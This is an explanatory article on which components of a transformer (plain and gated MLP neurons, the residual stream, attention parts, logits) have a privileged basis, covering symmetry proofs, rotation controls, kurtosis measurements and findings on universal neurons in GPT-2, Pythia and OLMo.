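# Which parts of a transformer have a privileged basis: MLP neurons, gated units, attention heads and logits

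## What a privileged basis is and how to test for one

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector, a list of numbers that are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A privileged basis is a set of axes for this space that the network's architecture or training singles out, so that they differ from axes pointing in random directions. If a space has no privileged basis, a second network could hold the same information along entirely different axes and still behave identically on every input. What the 812th coordinate responds to would then reflect little more than an arbitrary choice of axes.

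The distinction matters in practice for interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what trained networks compute. Researchers often start by picking one coordinate, collecting the inputs that give it the highest values, and looking for a shared theme. This procedure returns inputs for any coordinate of any space. If they share a theme, whether it reflects the network's computation depends partly on whether that coordinate's axis differs from a rotated one.

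### The transformer in a few terms

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector x of d numbers. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, which has one vector per token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several heads multiplies x by three matrices to get a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x, all with far fewer entries than x. For each position, the head takes the dot products of that position's query with the keys at the same position and earlier ones. It passes these scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result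 by their total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes a hidden vector h = σ(W_in x) and adds W_out h to the residual stream. The activation function σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coordinates of h are the MLP neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each layer, 3.5 times the width of its residual stream, but its MLP is a gated variant in which each hidden unit is a product of two terms. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns x into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

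A normalisation step also rescales x before each block reads it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that neighbouring weight matrices can absorb everything in this step except the division by the vector's overall size. Apart from that division, all blocks read from and write to the residual stream linearly.

### Inserting a matrix and cancelling it

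Suppose one weight matrix produces an internal vector z = W₁x and the next matrix multiplies it to give W₂z. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The internal vector becomes Mz, whose coordinates may be very different from those of z, but the output is still W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x. This change of coordinates is a function-preserving transformation because it leaves every output of the network unchanged.

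We can therefore test any component by inserting M into its space, trying to cancel it in the weights on either side, and checking which choices of M leave the function unchanged. Rotations are the informative choices because they preserve all lengths and angles and change only how the activations sit relative to the axes. If every rotation cancels, no axis is special. If only reorderings and rescalings of the coordinates cancel, the axes are fixed, and only the units' order and scale are arbitrary. In some spaces, rotations within blocks of coordinates cancel but rotations that mix blocks do not, so the architecture singles out the blocks but not the axes within them.

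A two-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Let z be (1, −1), and let M rotate the plane anticlockwise by 45 degrees, which sends z to (√2, 0). In a purely linear layer, the next matrix absorbs the reverse rotation, which restores (1, −1), so nothing downstream changes. If a ReLU sits between the rotation and its reverse, the result does change. Without the rotation, ReLU clips the negative coordinate and (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). With the rotation, ReLU receives (√2, 0), which has no negative entry to clip, and the reverse rotation yields (1, −1).

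No choice of output matrix can compensate for the rotation. For z = (−1, 1), ReLU without the rotation gives (0, 1). The rotation changes z to (−√2, 0), ReLU maps that to (0, 0), and no matrix can recover (0, 1) from a zero vector. Adding a constant does not help either, because the input (0, 0) also ends up at (0, 0) but needs a different output. Swapping the coordinates, however, can be undone after ReLU: (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0), which is the same as applying ReLU to (1, −1) directly.

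*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general condition. With a function σ between the two matrices, a change of basis M can be cancelled if σ(Mz) = M′σ(z) for some invertible matrix M′, since the following weights can absorb M′. A linear layer allows every invertible M, whereas functions like ReLU that act on each coordinate separately allow little beyond reorderings and rescalings. The survey also covers an exception, the radial activation σ(z) = f(‖z‖)z, which scales a vector by an amount that depends only on its length. It is nonlinear, but rotating a vector before or after applying it gives the same result. An ordinary MLP layer therefore has a privileged basis because its activation function acts on each coordinate separately, not just because the function is nonlinear.

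To support a claim about the architecture, the weights on both sides of the hidden vector h have to absorb M. One can always rotate h after the activation function and let W_out undo the rotation, because W_out is linear. But the rotated vector is no longer an elementwise function of W_in x, and the network now has an extra matrix after the activation function that the standard architecture lacks. This one-sided rotation is useful instead as an experimental control.

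### Three claims under one name

The term comes from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits papers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues defined a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. They classed tokens, attention patterns, MLP activations and logits as privileged, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as not privileged. The argument with M and its inverse followed about six months later in *Softmax Linear Units* and appeared again in *Toy Models of Superposition* (both Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original definition nearly unchanged and adds that the encouragement comes from transforms that are not rotation-invariant.

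That definition combines the mathematical fact that no adjustment of the weights cancels a rotation with the conjecture that features will line up with the axes as a result. It helps to separate three claims. A basis is *privileged by architecture* if adjusting the weights cannot cancel a rotation of its axes. It is *privileged in practice* if the native axes of the trained model differ measurably from rotated ones, whatever the architecture requires. An axis is *interpretable* if its activation tracks something a person can name. Neither of the first two properties reliably implies the next, though people easily assume it does.

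If the neurons in a ReLU layer all have biases so large that they stay positive on every input in the data, ReLU never clips anything and the layer acts on this data as a linear map. The architecture still rules out rotation, since some unusual input would trigger the clipping, but the variation in the activations need not favor the neuron axes. "Softmax Linear Units", by Elhage and colleagues, raises the more realistic worry that, although the activation function creates an incentive for features to align with neurons, a large enough gain from packing in extra features would overwhelm it.

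A basis can also be privileged in practice where the architecture gives no reason for it. The evidence for this rests on kurtosis, which measures how heavy-tailed a set of values is. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and rises when a few values dominate. It can detect special axes because a vector built from randomly oriented features should have a kurtosis near 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, and sums of Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. By contrast, a vector of 4,096 coordinates with a single nonzero entry has a kurtosis of 4,094. A random rotation spreads that entry over all the coordinates, each typically about 1/64 of the original size, and the kurtosis drops to about 3.

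Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ran this comparison on a language model with 200 million parameters. They found kurtosis far above 3 on the native axes of the residual stream and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. They suspect that the Adam optimiser used in training causes the high values. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features could have Gaussian activations.

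A heavy tail also doesn't show what a coordinate represents. A neuron with a clearly privileged axis may still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues cite a neuron in an image network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They acknowledge that these might have something hidden in common, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together.

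One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, but this interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were frequently active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparser, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles.

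Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two features in a two-neuron space each point at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic. A rotation can still separate these features, because there are only as many features as dimensions. No rotation can separate five features in two dimensions, so under superposition, finding a better set of perpendicular axes cannot separate the features.

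Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to that difficulty. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation vector has entries, and writes the vector as a sum of a few of them. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the encoder computes f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where x can be any activation vector in the network, g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and most entries of f are zero. The learned directions can point anywhere, so the method doesn't need the activation space to have a privileged basis.

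Interpretability does not require a privileged basis, either. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are a standard example of a space that one can rotate freely, yet researchers have found a direction in them that tracks gender by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". There is just no reason to expect that direction to coincide with a coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues conclude in the toy-models paper that a privileged basis is a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. This looks slightly too strong as a statement about architecture, because the 2023 study found special coordinates in the residual stream, but it is a sensible default where no measurement exists.

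### The rotation control and its origin in image networks

Finding a clear interpretation of one neuron is weak evidence that neurons are special, because a random direction might have been just as easy to interpret. A rotation control checks this by repeating the measurement on randomly rotated axes. This comparison is older than the term "privileged basis" and was used early on in image recognition, where an initial conclusion was later reversed.

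Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether the units of a network's last feature layer form a "distinguished basis". In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier, they found the held-out images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. In both networks, the images in each set shared visible properties, such as a stroke in a particular place, and the random directions looked as meaningful as the units. They concluded that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole and that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

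Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and treated the regions above the threshold as the unit's predicted location of a concept. They then compared these regions with the labelled ones, dividing the total area of their intersection across the dataset by the total area of their union. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, but they report that changing it did not affect the relative ordering of networks. A layer's score was the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector.

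Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version of the network trained to recognise places, and then to the same layer after a rotation drawn uniformly at random. The rotated axes yielded 80% fewer distinct detectors. When they turned the axes gradually towards the random rotation, the count fell as the rotation grew. The rotation didn't affect what the network could do, because the following layers can undo it before using the activations. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but differ greatly in interpretability, as measured by how many of their coordinates match a named concept.

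The two studies probably disagreed because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top-scoring images. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top-scoring images for a rotated axis looked highly consistent even though the axis tracked the concept less well than a native unit did. The difference showed up only in the overlap score across the whole dataset. A handful of extreme examples can make almost any direction look coherent, so labeling language-model neurons from their strongest activations carries the same risk.

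The follow-up also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on two other datasets, and the number of detectors dropped in both. In another test, the researchers froze the lower layers of one network, rotated their output and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the upper layers learned the task about as well without the native axes.

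The score can detect only concepts in the labelled collection. The rotated axes also still produced about a fifth as many detectors as the native ones, so one convincing unit is weak evidence that its layer's axes are special. In the same fifth layer, human raters agreed with an existing interpretation for 194 of the 256 units, which leaves about a quarter without an agreed meaning even though the layer's axes, taken together, are clearly special.

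The special axes in one network may not recur in another. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal confirm that trained networks, unlike purely linear ones, cannot invert arbitrary rotations of their representations. They also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found that even wide image networks do not converge to a unique basis. The match improved significantly when they froze a few early layers to be identical in both networks. A list of what each unit means in one trained model therefore needs rechecking before anyone applies it to another, even one with the same architecture and training data.

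## MLP neurons with an elementwise activation function

GPT-2 and Pythia, two heavily studied families of open language models, use the plain MLP block, y = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where f is the activation function and b_in and b_out are learned constants called biases. Both use GELU, f(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. GELU nearly matches ReLU far from zero but curves smoothly where ReLU has a corner. SiLU, f(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)), has a similar shape. Most newer open models use gated units, which allow some extra freedoms, but the proof that the neuron axes are special is simplest for the plain block.

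### Which changes of basis pass through f

Suppose we insert an invertible matrix A just before f. The output weights can cancel it only if some invertible matrix B satisfies f(Az) = B f(z) for every z, which is the condition that Zhao and colleagues give. For a single output coordinate i, the condition reads

f(A_i1 z_1 + A_i2 z_2 + …) = B_i1 f(z_1) + B_i2 f(z_2) + …

If f is smooth, like GELU, we can differentiate both sides with respect to z_j and then with respect to a different coordinate z_k. The right side becomes zero because each of its terms depends on only one coordinate. The left side becomes A_ij A_ik f″(A_i1 z_1 + …). GELU is curved, so f″ is nonzero at some point, and we can choose z so that the sum equals that point. So A_ij A_ik = 0 for every pair of different coordinates, which means that row i of A has only one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, the nonzero entries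 of different rows are in different columns, so A can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a constant.

The left side now depends on one coordinate, so the right side must too, and the condition for each neuron reduces to f(ct) = b f(t), with c and b nonzero. Near zero, GELU equals t/2 + t²/√(2π) plus higher-order terms. Matching the terms in t gives b = c, and matching the terms in t² gives b = c², so c = 1. The same argument gives c = 1 for SiLU, which begins with t/2 + t²/4. Reorderings of the neurons are therefore the only changes of basis that can be moved from one side of GELU or SiLU to the other.

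ReLU has no curvature away from its corner, so the proof uses the corner instead. The left side has a crease wherever A_i1 z_1 + A_i2 z_2 + … = 0, while the right side can have creases only where a coordinate is zero. In two dimensions, for example, no weighted sum of ReLU(z_1) and ReLU(z_2) has a crease along the diagonal line z_1 + z_2 = 0. Row i must therefore again have a single nonzero entry. Any positive c works, with b = c. A negative c fails because ReLU(c) is 0, so setting t = 1 would force b to be 0.

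| Activation function | Changes of basis that the weights can cancel |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings |
| tanh | Reorderings and sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU | Reorderings only |

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove the lemma in essentially this way for the case B = A. Their paper is a technical report written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, not a journal or conference paper, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. They credit the result to Sussmann (1992) and Chen and colleagues (1993), who found the symmetries of tanh networks, and to Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Godfrey and colleagues let B differ from A. Their worked cases include ReLU and the sigmoid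 but not GELU or SiLU, and the power-series step above shows that letting B differ from A adds no symmetries for those two. Zhao and colleagues trace the reordering symmetry, which is part of the result, to Hecht-Nielsen (1990).

The lemma covers changes of basis that work for all weights, but particular weights can allow more changes. For instance, if two neurons have identical input weights and biases, we can move any part of one neuron's output weights to the other without changing the function the MLP computes.

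### What is arbitrary about a single neuron

A neuron's index is arbitrary in all these networks, and in a ReLU network its scale is arbitrary too. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change the layer's output, so an activation of 8 in one neuron is not meaningfully larger than an activation of 2 in another. It is fairer to compare neurons by their activation multiplied by the length of their output weight vector, because rescaling does not change that product.

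Training may still settle on a particular scale. Godfrey and colleagues note that their theory leaves out weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces the scaling symmetry. If we ignore the bias, rescaling a ReLU neuron by c changes its penalty to c²‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖²/c², where w_in and w_out are its input and output weight vectors. The penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, so weight decay favours neurons whose input and output weight vectors have the same length.

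A GELU neuron has no exact freedom of scale, but it comes close when the inputs to its activation function are mostly far from zero. GELU is almost the same as ReLU for inputs at or beyond ±3, since GELU(3) is about 2.996 and GELU(−3) is about −0.004.

ReLU and GELU both fix the sign of a neuron. ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, and the same identity holds for GELU, so flipping a neuron's input weights adds a term linear in the input that changing its output weights cannot cancel. A neuron that is active on French text therefore can't be swapped for one that is active on everything except French. The neuron's direction is also fixed. Godfrey and colleagues show that the permitted changes of basis for ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself. They also show that any finite set of rays that all of these changes map onto itself must lie along the neuron axes, in the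 positive or negative direction.

They checked the theory on a five-layer image network. They transformed the input to one activation layer, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with positive rescalings. The rotation came before the ReLU, so the later layers could not undo it.

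### Hidden coordinates and the MLP's output

The argument for a privileged basis applies to the hidden vector h = f(W_in x + b_in), not to the MLP's output y, although "MLP activations" could mean either. In GPT-2 Small, h has 3,072 entries per layer and y has 768. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of all 3,072 neurons, and the block adds y to the residual stream without applying another activation function. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, y rotates too, but h does not change. So the privileged basis of h gives no reason to inspect individual coordinates of y.

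Each neuron has two directions in the residual stream. It reads along w_in, its row of W_in, and writes along w_out, its column of W_out. If we rotate the stream, both directions rotate with it, and the dot product of w_in with x stays the same. An MLP layer therefore picks out several thousand directions in the residual stream, far too many to all be perpendicular to one another, and nothing makes them line up with the stream's coordinate axes.

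Godfrey and colleagues have evidence from image networks that the activation function accounts for the difference. They repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment on the output of a residual block, counting how many coordinates match a labelled visual concept. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the addition to the residual path, the count fell as the axes turned away from the native ones. When they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, the count no longer fell. In ConvNeXt, an image network that also has no activation function at that point, the count rose with rotation. A transformer's residual stream resembles these last two cases. The comparison is imperfect because both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching coordinates on any axes, so rotation had fewer matches to remove.

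### Why a fixed axis can still be polysemantic

The lemma fixes the axes along which f acts, but it puts no limit on how many features drive each neuron. A layer with two ReLU neurons and three features shows how sharing can pay. Let each feature be either absent or present with strength 1. Feature A activates neuron 1, feature B activates neuron 2, and feature C activates both, giving hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The next layer can recover the three features as

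A = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), B = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), C = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

If at most one feature is present, the next layer decodes all three features correctly. Errors occur only when features coincide. For example, A and B together also produce (1, 1), which the next layer decodes as C. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of tokens. A layer with one neuron for A and the other for B would miss C on 1% of tokens, so the shared arrangement makes far fewer errors. Both neurons in the shared arrangement are polysemantic, but this does not make their axes any less privileged.

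The arrangement also depends on the ReLUs in the next layer. When only B is present, h₁ − h₂ equals −1. A linear readout would give A a value of −1, but a ReLU sets this interference to zero. Removing small positive interference also requires a threshold. Suppose a readout receives 1 from its own feature and up to 0.1 from unrelated ones. A bias of −0.1 reduces the interference to 0 after the ReLU, but also lowers the output for the real feature from 1 to 0.9.

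The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use this mechanism. They reconstruct a list of features x as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) and are trained to minimize squared error weighted by each feature's importance. Without the final ReLU, the trained network keeps only as many features as it has hidden dimensions. The compressed vector Wx has no privileged basis because no activation function is applied to it, so Elhage and colleagues also studied versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer. In those versions, when features were frequently present, they tended to line up with individual neurons. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several features each.

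These models show that a network can benefit from using one privileged axis to represent several features. But they assume that the features are independent and chosen in advance by the experimenter, and neither is true of real text. How often trained language models use an axis this way has to be measured.

### When alignment with a neuron pays

Giving a feature its own neuron helps when the network has to apply a nonlinear function to that feature alone. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons that respond only to x. If another feature also affects either neuron's input, its presence shifts that neuron's threshold away from x = 0, and the output can be wrong.

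For a feature that the layer only passes along, the incentive to align with a neuron can be very weak. Suppose two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two ReLU neurons without biases, so that the neurons compute ReLU of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and of (x₁ − x₂)/√2. When x₁ alone equals 1, the hidden vector is about (0.71, 0.71), and when x₂ alone equals 1, it is about (0.71, 0). A linear readout, √2h₂ for the first feature and √2(h₁ − h₂) for the second, recovers both cases exactly. It fails only when both features are present, returning 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens, this error occurs about once in 10,000 tokens, and other training pressures can easily outweigh the incentive to avoid it.

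Sometimes the directions a computation uses do not match the inputs a person would name. For example, a single ReLU layer can approximate the product of two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with a few neurons reading x + y to approximate the first square and a few reading x − y to approximate the second. A researcher who varies one input at a time would find a neuron that responds to large x and also to large y, and might call it polysemantic. But the neuron responds to both because the computation uses their sum, and there is no superposition because there are only two features and two dimensions.

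### Findings from GPT-2, Pythia and a one-layer model

Most studies that directly tested single neurons in ungated language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the models were small by current standards.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the network's activations. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k to see how many neurons the model uses to represent each property. In early layers, many properties needed a combination of several polysemantic neurons. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to broader context, such as whether the text is in French. A successful probe with k = 1 shows that one neuron carries the property, but the neuron may also respond to other things, because a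 probe tests only for the label that the researcher supplies.

Another approach is to test whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons, and image networks partly do. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When they allowed only reorderings and positive rescalings of neurons at the join, accuracy dropped by less than about 10% at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear map, accuracy barely dropped. This gap means that one network's neurons are not just a reordered and rescaled copy of the other's.

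Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matches between individual neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others. They then repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is the first result minus the second, averaged over the four other models. This controls for rotation, because a neuron that correlates just as strongly with a mixed axis scores about zero.

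"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classified a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small, a gap that surprised the researchers. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some were active on tokens beginning with a particular letter, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active on medical text.

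The inputs to these neurons' activation functions were usually negative and occasionally very positive, with high kurtosis across tokens, as expected of neurons that detect something rare. The other neurons typically had a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. For a large majority of neurons, then, kurtosis is no evidence that their axes are special in practice, even though the architecture privileges all of them.

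Despite the low percentages, some of the remaining neurons may also be meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, and a feature that has its own neuron in one model may be spread over several in another. But they chose identical architectures and training data to make matches as likely as possible, so there is little reason to expect more overlap between models that differ in those respects.

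In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked GPT-2 Small through training. Comparing one pair of models at a time on 5 million tokens, they found that 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000. The threshold strongly affects this share. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 cut it to 2.41%. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

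Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing the universal neurons had a large effect, while removing all the others had very little. This would mean that about 94% of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons barely affect its predictions, which is hard to believe. Nandan and colleagues describe no comparison with an equally large random set of neurons, and the effect was disproportionately large in the first layer. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, as Gurnee and colleagues had reported, which alone would make removing them more damaging. The result is better evidence that some universal neurons matter than that the non-universal ones don't.

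*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder trained on the neurons' activations. It concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater who did not know which were neurons and which were directions scored how well an interpretation fitted each one. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for directions.

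That is strong evidence that the neurons are far from the most interpretable directions in this layer. It also fits the superposition account, since the useful directions greatly outnumber the neurons and most of them are not neurons. But it does not show whether the neurons are more interpretable than randomly rotated axes. The autoencoder searches for sparse directions and can use eight times as many as there are neurons, so its directions could be much more interpretable than the neurons even if the neurons are more interpretable than random axes.

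## Gated units: SwiGLU and its relatives

Most current open language models use a gated MLP, in which every hidden unit reads from the residual stream twice. Unit i has a gate vector g_i and an up vector u_i, which both read from the stream, and a down vector d_i, which writes to it. For an input x, the unit computes the activation

a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) (u_i · x)

and adds a_i d_i to the residual stream. We can call g_i · x the gate input and u_i · x the linear value. In matrix form, the whole layer computes W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

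Noam Shazeer introduced several versions of this layer for transformers in 2020, which differ only in the function applied to the gate input. SwiGLU uses SiLU, also known as Swish, and appears in Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and OLMo. GeGLU uses GELU and appears in Google's Gemma models. ReGLU uses ReLU and is rarer, though ReluLLaMA, a conversion of Llama 2, has it. The bilinear version has no activation function and appears mainly in research models. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that it still outperforms ordinary ReLU layers at language modelling and comes close to SwiGLU.

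### Which changes of coordinates cancel

Write p for the vector of gate inputs, q for the vector of linear values and σ for the gate's activation function. Suppose we insert an invertible matrix A before the activation function and another, B, into the linear values, and try to undo both with a matrix C⁻¹ after the product. This works if

σ(Ap) ⊙ Bq = C(σ(p) ⊙ q)

for every p and q. Now let q be 1 in coordinate k and 0 elsewhere. For output coordinate i, the condition becomes

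B_ik σ(A_i1 p_1 + A_i2 p_2 + …) = C_ik σ(p_k).

Row i of B must have a nonzero entry, say in column k. The right side then depends only on p_k, so row i of A can have a nonzero entry only in column k. If row i of B had a second nonzero entry in another column, the same argument would confine row i of A to that column too. Row i of A would then be all zeros, and A would not be invertible. So A and B can only reorder and rescale the units, and both must reorder them in the same way.

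The remaining condition for each unit is βσ(αt) = γσ(t), where α scales the gate vector, β scales the up vector and γ scales the resulting activation. For SiLU and GELU, the same power series argument as for plain activations gives α = 1, so γ = β. The gate vector is therefore fixed, but we can multiply u_i by any nonzero number c, including a negative one, and divide d_i by c without changing the output.

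| Gated layer | What the weights can cancel, besides reordering |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, GeGLU | Multiplying u_i by any nonzero c and dividing d_i by c |
| ReGLU | The same, plus multiplying g_i by any positive b and dividing d_i by b |
| Bilinear | The same, with b of either sign, plus exchanging g_i and u_i |

None of these changes mixes different units, so the architecture privileges the units' axes, as it does for plain MLP neurons. Particular weights can again allow changes that do mix units. For example, if two units have the same gate vector, their linear values are always multiplied by the same number, so we can mix their up vectors with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in their down vectors.

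The freedom in u_i is useful in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues prove that the activation function determines when a scaling adapter, a small set of learned multipliers, can be folded into the preceding weights. In a gated layer, multipliers on the hidden units can always be folded in, because each up vector u_i can be scaled by its unit's multiplier.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) uses function-preserving transformations to hide a user's text from the server that runs the model. The user's device secretly rotates the coordinates and adjusts the weights to match. In a GPT-2-style block, the method rotates the residual stream, queries, keys and values, but only reorders the hidden layer of the MLP. In a SwiGLU layer, random signs and scales on the up and down vectors would also preserve the function.

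### The sign of an activation is a convention

Suppose a SwiGLU unit has a gate input of 2 and a linear value of 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.28 and the unit adds 5.28d to the residual stream. If we replace u with −u and d with −d, the gate input is still 2, but the linear value becomes −3 and the activation becomes −5.28. The unit now adds −5.28 times −d, which is the same vector as before, so no test of the model's outputs can distinguish the two versions.

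Training doesn't determine the sign either. Weight decay can fix the scale of u relative to d, but it penalizes both signs equally. Whether a unit's strongest activations are positive or negative therefore depends on the random starting weights.

Unit 9,634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B has activations of opposite sign in two analyses by Gerstner and Schütze. In *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting gated units, its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, and the negative extreme occurs where the next word is one like "meanwhile". In the earlier analysis, the range is −3.48 to 5.12, with "Meanwhile" at the positive extreme. The up and down vectors also have opposite signs in the two analyses, so both describe the same computation. A reader who compared only the activations might think that the unit had reversed its role.

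But SiLU fixes the sign of the gate vector, just as GELU fixes the sign of a plain neuron, so the sign of the gate input is meaningful in a way that the sign of the activation is not.

### A condition and a signed message

We can also write the unit's contribution as SiLU(g · x) times (d uᵀ)x, where the matrix d uᵀ reads along u and writes along d. Multiplying u by c and dividing d by c leaves this matrix unchanged. A gated unit therefore has an "on" condition, which g determines, and a signed message, which u and d determine together, and neither depends on the choice of c. When the gate is on, the message can push the residual stream along d or in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of u · x.

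For example, a unit might be on in questions and write along a direction that raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "no". Its large positive and large negative activations would both come from questions, but they would have opposite effects on the answer. A researcher who looked only at the positive activations would describe half of what the unit does. One who looked at the top examples from both ends might see two unrelated features, although the unit turns on under the same condition and writes along the same direction in both cases.

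Since the gate input can be negative as well, there are four cases to describe. With a linear value of 3 or −3, they look like this:

| Gate input | Linear value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1.28 | 3 | −0.84 |
| −1.28 | −3 | 0.84 |

Of the positive activations in the first and last rows, one comes from two positive factors and the other from two negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze therefore record the four sign combinations separately for each unit. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text, counted how often each combination occurs, and saved the 16 strongest examples of each.

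For unit 9,634, the down vector in GLUScope's version resembles the direction of the token "again" in the unembedding matrix. The gate and up vectors point roughly the opposite way. The gate input was positive and the linear value negative on 67.7% of tokens, even though the similarity between the gate and up vectors suggests that the two values should usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive. When the signs differ in this way, the unit writes against "again", and in the strongest examples the next word is usually another adverb, such as "instead" or "later".

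Both factors were negative on 17.34% of tokens, and the strongest examples of this case were the easiest to interpret. In these examples, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once". The product of two negative factors is positive, so the unit makes "again" more likely. These activations never exceed 1.58, so a conventional list of the largest positive and negative activations would miss them. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the two remaining cases, where the linear value is positive.

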